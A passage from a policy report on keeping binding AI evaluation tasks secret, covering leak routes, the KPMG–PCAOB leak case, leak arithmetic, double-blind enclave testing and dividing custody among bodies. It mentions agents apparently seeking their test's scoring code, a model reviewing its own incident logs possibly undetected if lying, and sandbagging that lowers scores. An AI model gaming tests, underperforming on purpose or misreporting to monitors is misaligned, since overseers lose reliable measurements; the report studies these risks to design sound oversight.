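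| Standards body | The agency that applies the standard | The agency, using an approved laboratory's result | The agency and the laboratory; in some places, the standards body | The courts above for the agency; ordinary civil courts for the others. The Court of Justice interprets a harmonised EU standard |
| International consortium | Each member's government | Each government, using the consortium's result | The government that acted on the score; the consortium only where its immunity allows | That government's own courts; a special tribunal if a treaty creates one |

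## How likely each arrangement is to leak

Once a task leaks, the custodian has to write and time a replacement, because a court can't restore the task's secrecy the way it can overturn a wrong score. Accidental leaks are common with existing benchmarks. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and others (2024), who found strong evidence that about half of the 31 models they tested had been trained on benchmark data.

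### Five routes

Tasks can leak through people, stolen files or the test itself, and each custodian has a different weak point.

| Route | Most exposed custodian | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who move to a developer | Regulator | One team sees the whole suite, and developers pay far more than governments |
| Task writers and human testers | Contractor | It relies on many temporary workers, some of whom may also work for developers |
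| Stolen copies | International consortium | It may store the tasks in several countries |
| Prompts that the developer can see during a run | Standards body | Its approved laboratories cannot by themselves compel a developer to switch off logging |
| The tested agent | Standards body or consortium | Each has several test sites to secure |

A contractor's staff can leak information without changing jobs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could accidentally carry knowledge of one company's systems to another. A contractor's staff could also accidentally reveal what a sealed task involves while helping a developer with an unrelated test.

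Every custodian needs people to write the tasks and people to attempt them, and any of these people could leak what they see. The custodian can limit the damage by showing each person only a few tasks. Someone who has attempted two tasks out of two hundred can leak only 1% of the suite, whereas an engineer who maintains the scoring code may know all of it.

Thieves can choose the least secure holder, so if ten institutes have full copies, good security at nine does not protect the suite from an attack on the tenth. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list insiders, cyberattacks and faulty processes as threats to remote testing, and warn that some attackers will be governments. They recommend combining technical, physical and legal protection. A small institute may struggle to afford all three at the level needed to stop a foreign intelligence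 service.

### How KPMG got hold of its regulator's plans

An auditing scandal shows how staff who leave a regulator can take its secrets with them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit American public companies. It inspects a sample of each firm's audits and keeps secret which ones it has chosen until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits by KPMG, one of the largest firms. KPMG then recruited a member of the team that had been inspecting it.

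The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what followed in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), and KPMG admitted the facts.

- 2015: Brian Sweet copied confidential files before he left the PCAOB to become a KPMG partner. They included the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing them. KPMG had already locked most of the audit files, so it used the list to prepare staff for inspectors' questions. Sweet also shared the selection criteria with a consultant that KPMG had hired to predict future inspections.
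- 2016: Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder had by then followed him from the PCAOB to KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, an inspector who was still at the PCAOB and had just missed a promotion, phoned her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. KPMG staff could still edit the audit files. They reviewed those of seven banks and suggested changes, while a partner told colleagues that the review was routine.
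- 2017: Wada passed on a list of 47 planned inspections. These audits were still in progress, so KPMG had more scope to improve them. A partner who received a warning about an inspection suspected where it had come from. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

The leak seems to have worked. In 2016 inspectors made no comments on how KPMG had audited banks' general loan-loss allowances, which they had often criticized before. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan-loss allowances at six, though the two groups of banks may have differed in other ways.

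Encryption would not have stopped Wada from reading names over the telephone. A forty-hour task is harder to dictate than names because it includes a computer environment and scoring code. But a developer might need only a good description to build similar tasks and train its system to fail them.

Tighter access rules might have helped. By 2016 Wada was inspecting a different audit firm, yet he could still get the list for KPMG. The SEC alleged in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) that he was seeking a job at KPMG when he leaked the plans. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards from other industries for protecting developers' secrets, and these would fit here too. Staff get only the information their role requires, different people handle different duties, temporary accounts expire automatically, and logs record who opened which file. A task custodian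 could cut off a person's access as soon as they moved to other work or began talking to a developer about a job.

### Penalties that did not last

KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC over its illicit use of PCAOB data and widespread cheating on its internal training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). In 2022 the PCAOB fined KPMG's former vice chair of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise those involved, and described the fine as its largest settled penalty against an individual (PCAOB, 2022).

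The criminal cases went less well for the government. In 2019, a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. Wada was sentenced to nine months and Middendorf to a year and a day, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. But in 2022, a federal appeals court ruled in another case that advance information about a regulator's plans was not "property" under the wire fraud law. The government conceded that it could no longer support the two convictions, and in December 2023 the court sent the case back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023).

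Four others had pleaded guilty, including Sweet and Holder, and courts threw out their convictions too. Holder had already served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

Leaks of sealed tasks might be easier to prosecute, because the tasks cost money to make and a contractor could sell them. But a legislature should not rely on general fraud law. It could make it a specific offence to disclose a sealed task, and a second offence to knowingly receive or use one. Without the second, a developer might let an individual employee take the blame. If a consortium held the tasks, every member country would need matching offences, or a leaker could work from the one with the weakest law.

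### The arithmetic of copies

Assume that each holder of the tasks has a 2% chance of leaking them in any year, and that a leak by one holder does not make a leak by another more likely. The 2% is invented, but it shows how risk grows with the number of holders. For n holders over t years, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98^(n × t)

One holder gives 2% in a year. Ten holders with full copies give 18%, and over three years their risk rises to 45%.

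A regulator that does everything itself counts as one holder. A contractor and an agency that keeps its own copy count as two, with a combined risk of about 4% a year. If a standards body supplied the full suite to five approved laboratories, the risk from the laboratories alone would be about 10% a year. Holders are not equally secure, though. A regulator that gives fifty people access to everything could easily be less secure than two organizations that each give access to three.

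Now suppose that each of ten holders has a different tenth of the tasks. The chance that something leaks is still 18%, but a single leak exposes only a tenth of the suite. On average, 2% of the tasks would leak each year, the same as with one holder. The consortium would be more likely to lose some tasks than with one holder, but less likely to lose all of them. This is usually better because it can replace twenty tasks much faster than two hundred.

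A divided key, like the one that could protect an escrow copy, works differently. Suppose that three people hold parts of the key and any two of them can open the encrypted suite. If each part has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least two leak is:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two parts could leak, and the second covers the case where all three leak. A thief would also need the encrypted file. The risk grows if nobody changes the key, because a thief could combine a part that leaked in the first year with one that leaks in the third. Over three years the risk reaches about 1%, compared with 0.35% if the custodian re-encrypts the suite with a new key every year and destroys the old file.

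These low figures apply only to tasks in storage. Someone has to decrypt a task to run or repair it, and it can then leak from the people and machines that handle it as easily as if the key had never been divided. A divided key is therefore most useful for backups, escrow deposits and reserve tasks that nobody needs to open for months.

### When one fault affects every holder

The calculation assumes that holders leak independently, but they may share software, a cloud provider or a supplier. If half of each holder's 2% risk came from a fault that would expose all of them at once, each holder would be as likely to leak as before, but the combined risks would change.

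| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a leak if holders are independent | Yearly chance if half the risk is shared | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 2% | The whole suite |
| Ten full copies | 18% | 11% | The whole suite |
| Ten separate tenths | 18% | 11% | Usually a tenth, but everything if the shared fault occurs |
| Key in three parts, any two of which open the store | 0.12% | 1% | The whole stored suite |

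Leaks with a shared cause tend to happen together. This makes it less likely that at least one of the ten copies leaks, but it makes the divided key more than eight times as risky, because the key's protection depends on its parts not leaking together. Besides coming from different organizations, key holders should therefore keep their parts on different systems.

AI testing has already had a fault of this kind. Irregular found that the same flaw in one test scenario caused the 2026 breaches its customers disclosed, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The incidents did not involve leaked tasks, but a similar fault in a task store could expose every customer's copy of the tasks. The article recommends keeping records that show, months later, which configuration a test used. With such records, a custodian that discovered a fault could retire only the affected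 tasks.

One leak can also make later ones more likely. Sweet moved to KPMG, Holder later did the same, and Holder's friendship with Wada gave the firm its next source. What happened in the first year made a leak in the third much more likely, so assuming the same risk every year would have underestimated the danger.

### Hiding the tasks during a test

Even perfectly secure storage does not keep tasks secret if the developer can read them when its system attempts them. Testers usually access an unreleased model through an API, a connection to the developer's computers, which receive every instruction as plain text. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this as the reason testers ran OpenAI's o3 only on the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark and withheld the benchmark's fully private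 set.

A promise not to keep logs depends on the developer's honesty and competence. Moving the model to the evaluator's computers would remove that dependence, but developers rarely hand over their weights. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which the model's owner and the evaluator each require something that the other wants to keep private.

With a binding suite, the model is in P_M ∩ R_E because the custodian needs to run it. The tasks are in P_E ∩ R_M if the developer needs to see them to challenge its score. A double-blind evaluation, in which sealed hardware hides the tasks from the developer and the model from the evaluator, would address the first overlap by letting the custodian run the model without obtaining it. But a developer disputing its score would still want to see the tasks.

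Google DeepMind announced a pilot of the method on 27 August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The pilot uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator should be unable to read. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software inside. The manufacturer vouches for the signature, so an outsider can check that the fingerprint came from a genuine chip.

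Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the test items and its own code.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a cloud service. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
3. Both request the signed fingerprint and compare it with that of the software they expect, a check known as attestation.
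4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its material for the other to practise with.
5. Each uploads its real material, and may black out secret parts of its code.
6. Each reviews the other's visible code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they have agreed should receive it.

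The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, running on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with reserve prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. AVERI staff encrypted the prompts beforehand, then decrypted and assessed the answers. Singapore's safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content. The pilot was a large advance on a 2024 trial with AISI and Anthropic, which used five rows of data and GPT-2, a model released in 2019.

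### What the hardware does not guarantee

An enclave prevents spying only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against the user, and the secrets inside the chip stay there. The software must also be trustworthy, because a program inside the enclave could copy the prompts and send them out despite the encryption.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the pilot. Rewriting Gemini to use only openly published components would have taken too much engineering work, so some proprietary code ran without being inspected or checked against the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild an exact copy of the enclave's operating system from its published source, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

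Google was therefore the developer under test, the cloud provider and part of the system that checked the cloud's security. That was reasonable for a pilot that everyone had agreed to. A binding test should use a cloud that the developer does not own and attestation from someone other than the developer, because the enclave is mainly meant to remove the need to trust the developer.

Hiding the model from the custodian also creates a risk that the developer will upload a weaker version than the one it sells, which matters more when the developer wants a low score. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. A fingerprint of the weights could serve this purpose if the custodian also had the legal power to check it against the version customers use.

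### Double-blind tests for agents

The pilot dealt with prompts and answers, but in a long task an agent may need to run programs, search files and use a network for hours. This poses five main difficulties.

- Size. The most capable models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters with encrypted connections, but the pilot used one chip.
- Networks. An enclave protects secrets partly by restricting what can leave it, so an agent could not browse the open internet. The custodian would have to build offline copies of the websites and services that a task requires.
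- Repairs. Testers often fix faulty tasks during a measurement. If both sides had to approve every change to the code, a developer could delay a test by withholding approval, so the law would have to set deadlines.
- Records. The custodian needs a full record of each attempt to tell a broken task from a failed one. The record might reveal how the model reasons, which the developer may want to hide.
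- Availability. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. This is easy to arrange for an afternoon but harder for a measurement that takes two weeks.

One design would put only the model in the enclave. The task's files, tools and simulated networks would stay on the custodian's computers, which would exchange encrypted messages with the enclave at each step. The custodian could repair a task without changing the code around the model. The custodian would see the agent's actions but not the weights, and the developer would see neither the tasks nor the actions. This design looks feasible, but the pilot did not test it.

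Legal agreements and code review may be a bigger obstacle than computing overhead, which Trask and colleagues report is less than 5%. They say the agreements and review now take more effort than the hardware. A regulator or consortium that tested the same few developers repeatedly could negotiate the agreements once and reuse much of the reviewed code. A contractor hired for a single model would have to do most of this work for one result.

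Sealed hardware might be particularly useful to a consortium. Institutes in London or Tokyo could send encrypted tasks to an enclave in the United States, so the model's weights would not have to leave the country and the American institute would not have to see the tasks. But whoever hosted the enclave could switch it off, and a government that wanted to stop foreign testing could order the host to do so.

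### The agent as a source of leaks

An agent with an unintended network connection could send a task's instructions and files elsewhere, or try to reach the answers and scoring code, which it is not supposed to see. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident seemed to have the goal of learning how their test was scored.

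A custodian should assume that a capable agent may look for the scoring code even if its developer has not told it to. The safest arrangement is to keep the answers and the scoring code on a separate machine and mark each attempt after the agent has stopped. Some tasks give the agent feedback as it works, so the custodian would have to accept more risk or redesign them.

Enclaves help less with this problem. They hide what happens during a test from the developer, whose staff then cannot watch for dangerous behaviour, so the custodian would have to do all the monitoring. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt automatically if a model altered its own weights or test environment, because the fingerprint would no longer match. An agent that stole an answer without altering either would not trigger this check.

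Finding out afterwards what an agent saw or sent can also be difficult. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records of the Hugging Face incident, even though it was one of the models involved. Reading everything by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had. If a custodian could not tell which tasks an agent had exposed, it would have to retire every task the agent could have reached. A regulator with all its tasks on one network might lose the whole suite this way, so even a single custodian should run its tasks in separate batches on separate machines.

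## Dividing the work among several custodians

Running tasks on separate machines limits what one agent can expose, but a single custodian's staff would still write, store, run and score everything. Supporters of a mixed arrangement see no need for one body to do all eight jobs. They also want only the tasks to be secret, so that outsiders can learn who wrote a test, who ran it and who checked the result without learning the test's contents.

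### Closed tasks and an open institution

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a division of this kind for private testers like those California plans to designate. It has four principles:

- Test findings are evidence, and regulators or courts decide what follows from them.
- Legislatures and standards bodies make the rules but do not carry out the tests.
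- Testers do not police themselves. A separate body approves them and reviews their work.
- Companies pay for the tests but do not choose the tester or control the findings.

Under a binding regime, the tester's figure would be evidence only until a public authority adopted it.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, compare AI tests with university entrance exams, whose questions stay secret although everyone knows who sets them. They want an exam board with rotating members from several institutions, which would publish statistics on the subjects and difficulty of each test. Whoever writes a task would first register its hash, a short code computed from the task file. Any change to the file would produce a different hash. Once a task is retired, the board would publish it, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the task hadn't changed since it was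 registered.

The PeerBench prototype retires tests continuously, which would be very expensive with forty-hour tasks. Retired tasks, like practice tasks, could also help a developer teach its system which tasks to fail. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) suggests an embargo of, for example, one evaluation cycle before publication. A horizon custodian would probably need a longer embargo, and could let vetted researchers inspect the tasks during it.

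### How a benchmark loses its validity

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give an economic argument for closed tasks and open procedures. In their model, a system's score is:

s = q + ξ + ε / B

Here q is the system's true ability, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random error and B is the benchmark's validity. Halving B doubles the effect of random error. A task adds most to B when its difficulty is close to what the best systems can manage, and it adds less as developers become able to predict it. Validity then changes from one period to the next:

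next B = (1 − δ) × B + A

Each year a suite loses a share δ of its validity, and renewal adds A. Suppose, for illustration, that a suite starts with a validity of 1, loses 20% a year and gains 0.2 a year from new tasks, so its validity stays at 1. If disclosing the tasks raised the yearly loss to 50%, validity would fall towards 0.4, and random error would have 2.5 times its former effect.

The model's conclusions about disclosure and independence follow directly from its assumptions.

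| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Disclosing live tasks makes them more predictable, and predictable tasks lose validity faster | Disclosing tasks lowers validity |
| Disclosing procedures makes the custodian more accountable, and accountability improves renewal | Disclosing procedures raises validity |
| Independence from the tested firms makes the custodian more accountable, and accountability improves renewal | Independence raises validity |

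The mathematics shows that these claims are consistent, but it doesn't test them. The paper's data cover more than 1,000 people on micro1, a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. Most earned more per hour there than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. That is some evidence that good task writers are scarce, although micro1 has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The data don't measure disclosure or independence.

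In the model, publishing procedures never makes tasks easier to predict, but a detailed breakdown of subjects and lengths could help a developer build imitations of them. Validity in the model also reduces only random error, while deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) would appear in the bias term. A suite could have high validity in this sense and still give a sandbagging system a misleadingly low score.

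In the paper, independence also guards against firms influencing the test. The more a score affects market access, the more a firm gains from such influence, and it can influence the choice of tasks without altering any results. For example, a developer whose system is near a forty-hour limit would benefit if the custodian retired the long tasks that system could complete.

Esposito and Zhang recommend publicly funded institutes modelled on bodies such as NIST, but a single independent institute with published procedures would be enough under their model. The case for dividing the work among several custodians depends more on whether they can check each other and continue the work when one of them fails.

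### A worked division

Suppose a suite has 228 tasks, as METR's did in January 2026. A standards body writes the method, and the state owns the tasks. Four contractors build and repair 57 tasks each on the regulator's computers, without keeping copies. The regulator runs the tests and certifies the score, and a safety institute in another country reruns a quarter of the tasks.

| Body | Jobs | What it sees | What it does not see |
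|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Specifies the method | Summary statistics from past tests | Live tasks |
| Each contractor | Writes, times and replaces its tasks | Its own 57 tasks, with answers and scoring code | The other 171 tasks |
| Regulator | Stores, runs, scores and certifies | All the tasks and test records | The model's weights, if sealed hardware hides them |
| Partner institute | Repeats a sample of runs | The 57 tasks in its sample | The other tasks, and the regulator's results until it has reported its own |
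| Developer | Supplies the system | The method, its score, the error bars and the number of tasks dropped | Tasks, answers and scoring code |
| Public | None | The method, the scores, who does each job, and retired tasks after a delay | Live tasks |

The regulator runs the tests because they are critical and sensitive, and Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in such work. Kalkar and colleagues would probably object, since they think the body that oversees testers should not do any testing. Hiring a fifth contractor to run the tests would meet that objection but expose the whole suite to another organization. In this arrangement, the partner institute provides the outside check.

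Scale AI says that under its 2025 agreement with the US government, the government would create benchmarks, independent bodies would run the tests, and developers could choose whether to share their results with the government. A binding regime could not give developers that choice. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes separating the computers from the authority to test. The National AI Research Resource, a US programme that provides computing power for research, would host models in an isolated facility, and the government's testing center would design the benchmarks. A regulator without enough hardware of its own could use such a facility.

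A public random draw after the main test would be a better way to choose the partner's sample than leaving the choice to the regulator, which could pick the tasks it had handled most carefully. However, if eight systems were tested each year, a fresh draw for each would show the partner about 90% of the suite within a year. Reusing one sample would avoid this, but the regulator's testers would soon learn which runs the partner would check.

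### What splitting does to precision

Dividing the tasks among writers does not reduce the precision of the official score if that score uses all the tasks. A score calculated from only some of them is less precise. If the tasks are interchangeable and independent, the standard error, which measures how much an estimate is likely to vary by chance, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. A score from a quarter of the suite therefore has twice the standard error of a score from the whole suite.

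Time horizons are estimated on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the standard error squares the ratio between the upper and lower ends of the interval. If the full suite gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, the upper end is about 6.5 times the lower. Doubling the standard error would raise that ratio to about 42.

| Tasks used | Standard error compared with the full suite | Interval in hours | Upper end divided by lower end |
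|---|---|---|---|
| 228 | 1 | 8.5 to 55 | 6.5 |
| 171 | 1.15 | 7.4 to 64 | 8.6 |
| 114 | 1.41 | 5.8 to 81 | 14 |
| 57 | 2 | 3.3 to 140 | 42 |

If a law restricted a system only when the whole interval lay above 40 hours, the estimate would have to reach about 102 hours on the full suite, or about 259 hours on a quarter of it. A very capable system could go unrestricted simply because the test was too small.

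Real tasks vary in how much information they give. Under the fitted curve, a task that a system completes half the time carries about five times as much information about the system's horizon as one it completes 95% of the time. A sample concentrated near the horizon could therefore lose less precision than the table suggests, but it would also expose the tasks that were most expensive to replace. Results on tasks that share a software environment may also be correlated, so 228 tasks may give less information than 228 independent ones would.

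The partner institute should compare its success rate on its 57 tasks with the regulator's on the same tasks, rather than calculate a horizon from them, because differences in task difficulty then affect both rates equally. With six runs per task, each side would have 342 attempts. If the runs were independent, chance alone would rarely separate the two success rates by more than about 7.5 percentage points.

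### Five events that could break a custodian

The table compares the worked division with each custodian acting alone.

| Event | Regulator | Contractor | Standards body | Consortium | Worked division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer buys a contractor | Little effect | Compromises the suite and the tester | Serious if the contractor supplied the tasks | Little effect unless members hired it | Loses a quarter of the tasks |
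| A government cuts funding | Testing and renewal stop | The contract ends, though staff may have other work | The method survives but the tasks go out of date | Other members can continue | Official testing stops, but the method survives |
| One holder leaks | Exposes the whole suite | Exposes the whole suite | Exposes the whole suite if laboratories have full copies | Exposes the suite or one member's part | Exposes everything if the regulator leaks, otherwise a quarter |
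| A state blocks foreign access | Stops tests only if the regulator is abroad | Stops tests only if the contractor is abroad | Stops tests at foreign laboratories | Stops tests by most members | Stops either the main test or the repeat |
| Two institutes get different scores | No second score, so errors stay hidden | Needs a second contractor with the same tasks | Can clarify the method but not inspect the tasks | Members investigate, but may have no final judge | The regulator decides after a joint review |

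#### A developer buys a contractor

FedScoop reported that Scale AI was the first outside evaluator the US AI Safety Institute authorized to test models on its behalf. After Meta bought a stake in Scale, some of Scale's customers worried that Meta could learn about their work. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) adds that Google also reportedly planned to cut ties. Governments did not necessarily share this concern. That October, four months after the deal, Scale announced a partnership with South Korea's safety institute.

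In the worked division, the regulator would retire the 57 tasks from the contractor that was bought and use the other 171, which would widen the example interval only to 7.4–64 hours. The regulator would also need a contract that let it end its relationship with the contractor. Existing independence rules may not be enough. The AI Evaluator Forum, through which evaluation organizations coordinate standards, has published minimum conditions for independent tests. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these conditions require an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the tested company but do not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. The Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter. It opposes letting any leading AI company own or govern an evaluator, or do other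 significant commercial business with one.

A strict rule could leave the regulator with few candidates. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. If only two suitable contractors remained, each would write half the suite, and losing one would lengthen the example interval to between 5.8 and 81 hours.

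#### A government cuts funding

Dividing the work among several bodies gives little protection if one government pays most of them. The contractors cannot sell the state's secret tasks to anyone else, and nobody can certify a score without the regulator. The partner's repeat tests might be cut first, because official scores would keep appearing without them. A levy on developers would help, and Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of it for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original testers could veto. The fund's administrator would pay for completed work without seeing the findings.

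#### One holder leaks

Dividing the work would lose more tasks on average than leaving it to a single regulator, because the regulator still has every task and people at five other organizations also see some of them. With the invented 2% yearly risk for each holder, the divided arrangement would lose about 4.5% of its tasks a year, compared with 2% for a regulator working alone.

A split does make some leaks easier to trace. Wohnig and colleagues suggest comparing systems' scores across test writers to detect collusion. If a system did unusually badly on one contractor's tasks, the regulator would know to investigate that contractor first. But on the example figures, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the system's horizon on those tasks differed from its horizon on the rest by a factor of more than eight. Comparing its results with other systems' results on the same tasks would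 help to reveal smaller gaps.

#### A state blocks foreign access

If the regulator and the developer are in the same country, a block on foreign testers stops the partner's repeat tests but not the official test. If the regulator is abroad, the block stops the official test. Contractors may also be hard to replace locally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that all the main specialist auditing organizations were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

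Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that safety institutes in countries with leading developers could run highly critical tests on behalf of others. A Japanese regulator could therefore partner with the American institute and ask it to run the full test if American models became unavailable abroad. Japan would still get a score but could not check it independently. It would also have to send the whole suite to the United States, or at least to sealed hardware there.

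#### Two institutes get different scores

Suppose the regulator records a 52% success rate on the shared sample and the partner records 41%. The gap of 11 points is too large to dismiss as chance. They could settle it in four steps:

1. Each submits its results and settings before seeing the other's.
2. They compare the runs task by task, looking for broken environments, different time limits and scoring errors.
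3. Both repeat the disputed tasks with the same settings.
4. The regulator certifies a score and publishes its reasons, along with any remaining disagreement.

Kalkar and colleagues would have a panel of other approved testers hear disputes over findings, and an arbitrator with binding authority hear disputes over access. A panel would be fairer to the partner than letting the regulator judge its own test, but its members would have to see the disputed tasks. The law would also have to specify whether the developer could sell its system during the review.

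### Coordination and responsibility

The example division involves seven organizations besides the developer. If they all dealt with each other directly, they would have 21 relationships to manage. Channelling everything through the regulator reduces this to six, but makes the regulator a bottleneck. For example, if a tester found a missing file during a run, the contractor would have to repair the task, the regulator would have to approve the change, and the partner would need the same version before repeating the run. One delay could hold up a product launch, so each contract would need a deadline for repairs.

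Dividing the work also makes it easier for each body to blame another for a faulty task. Kalkar and colleagues would let several testers share an evaluation as long as one lead organization remained accountable. In the example division, the lead would have to be the regulator, which would defend every certified score in court, even when the mistake was in a contractor's task.

This arrangement is meant to divide power, yet it gives the regulator a great deal of it. The regulator holds the whole suite, runs the official test and decides what to do when its partner disagrees. A partner free to publish its own findings would make a bad decision harder to hide, but could not overturn it. Overturning it would take a court or an appeals body that could examine the disputed tasks in secret.
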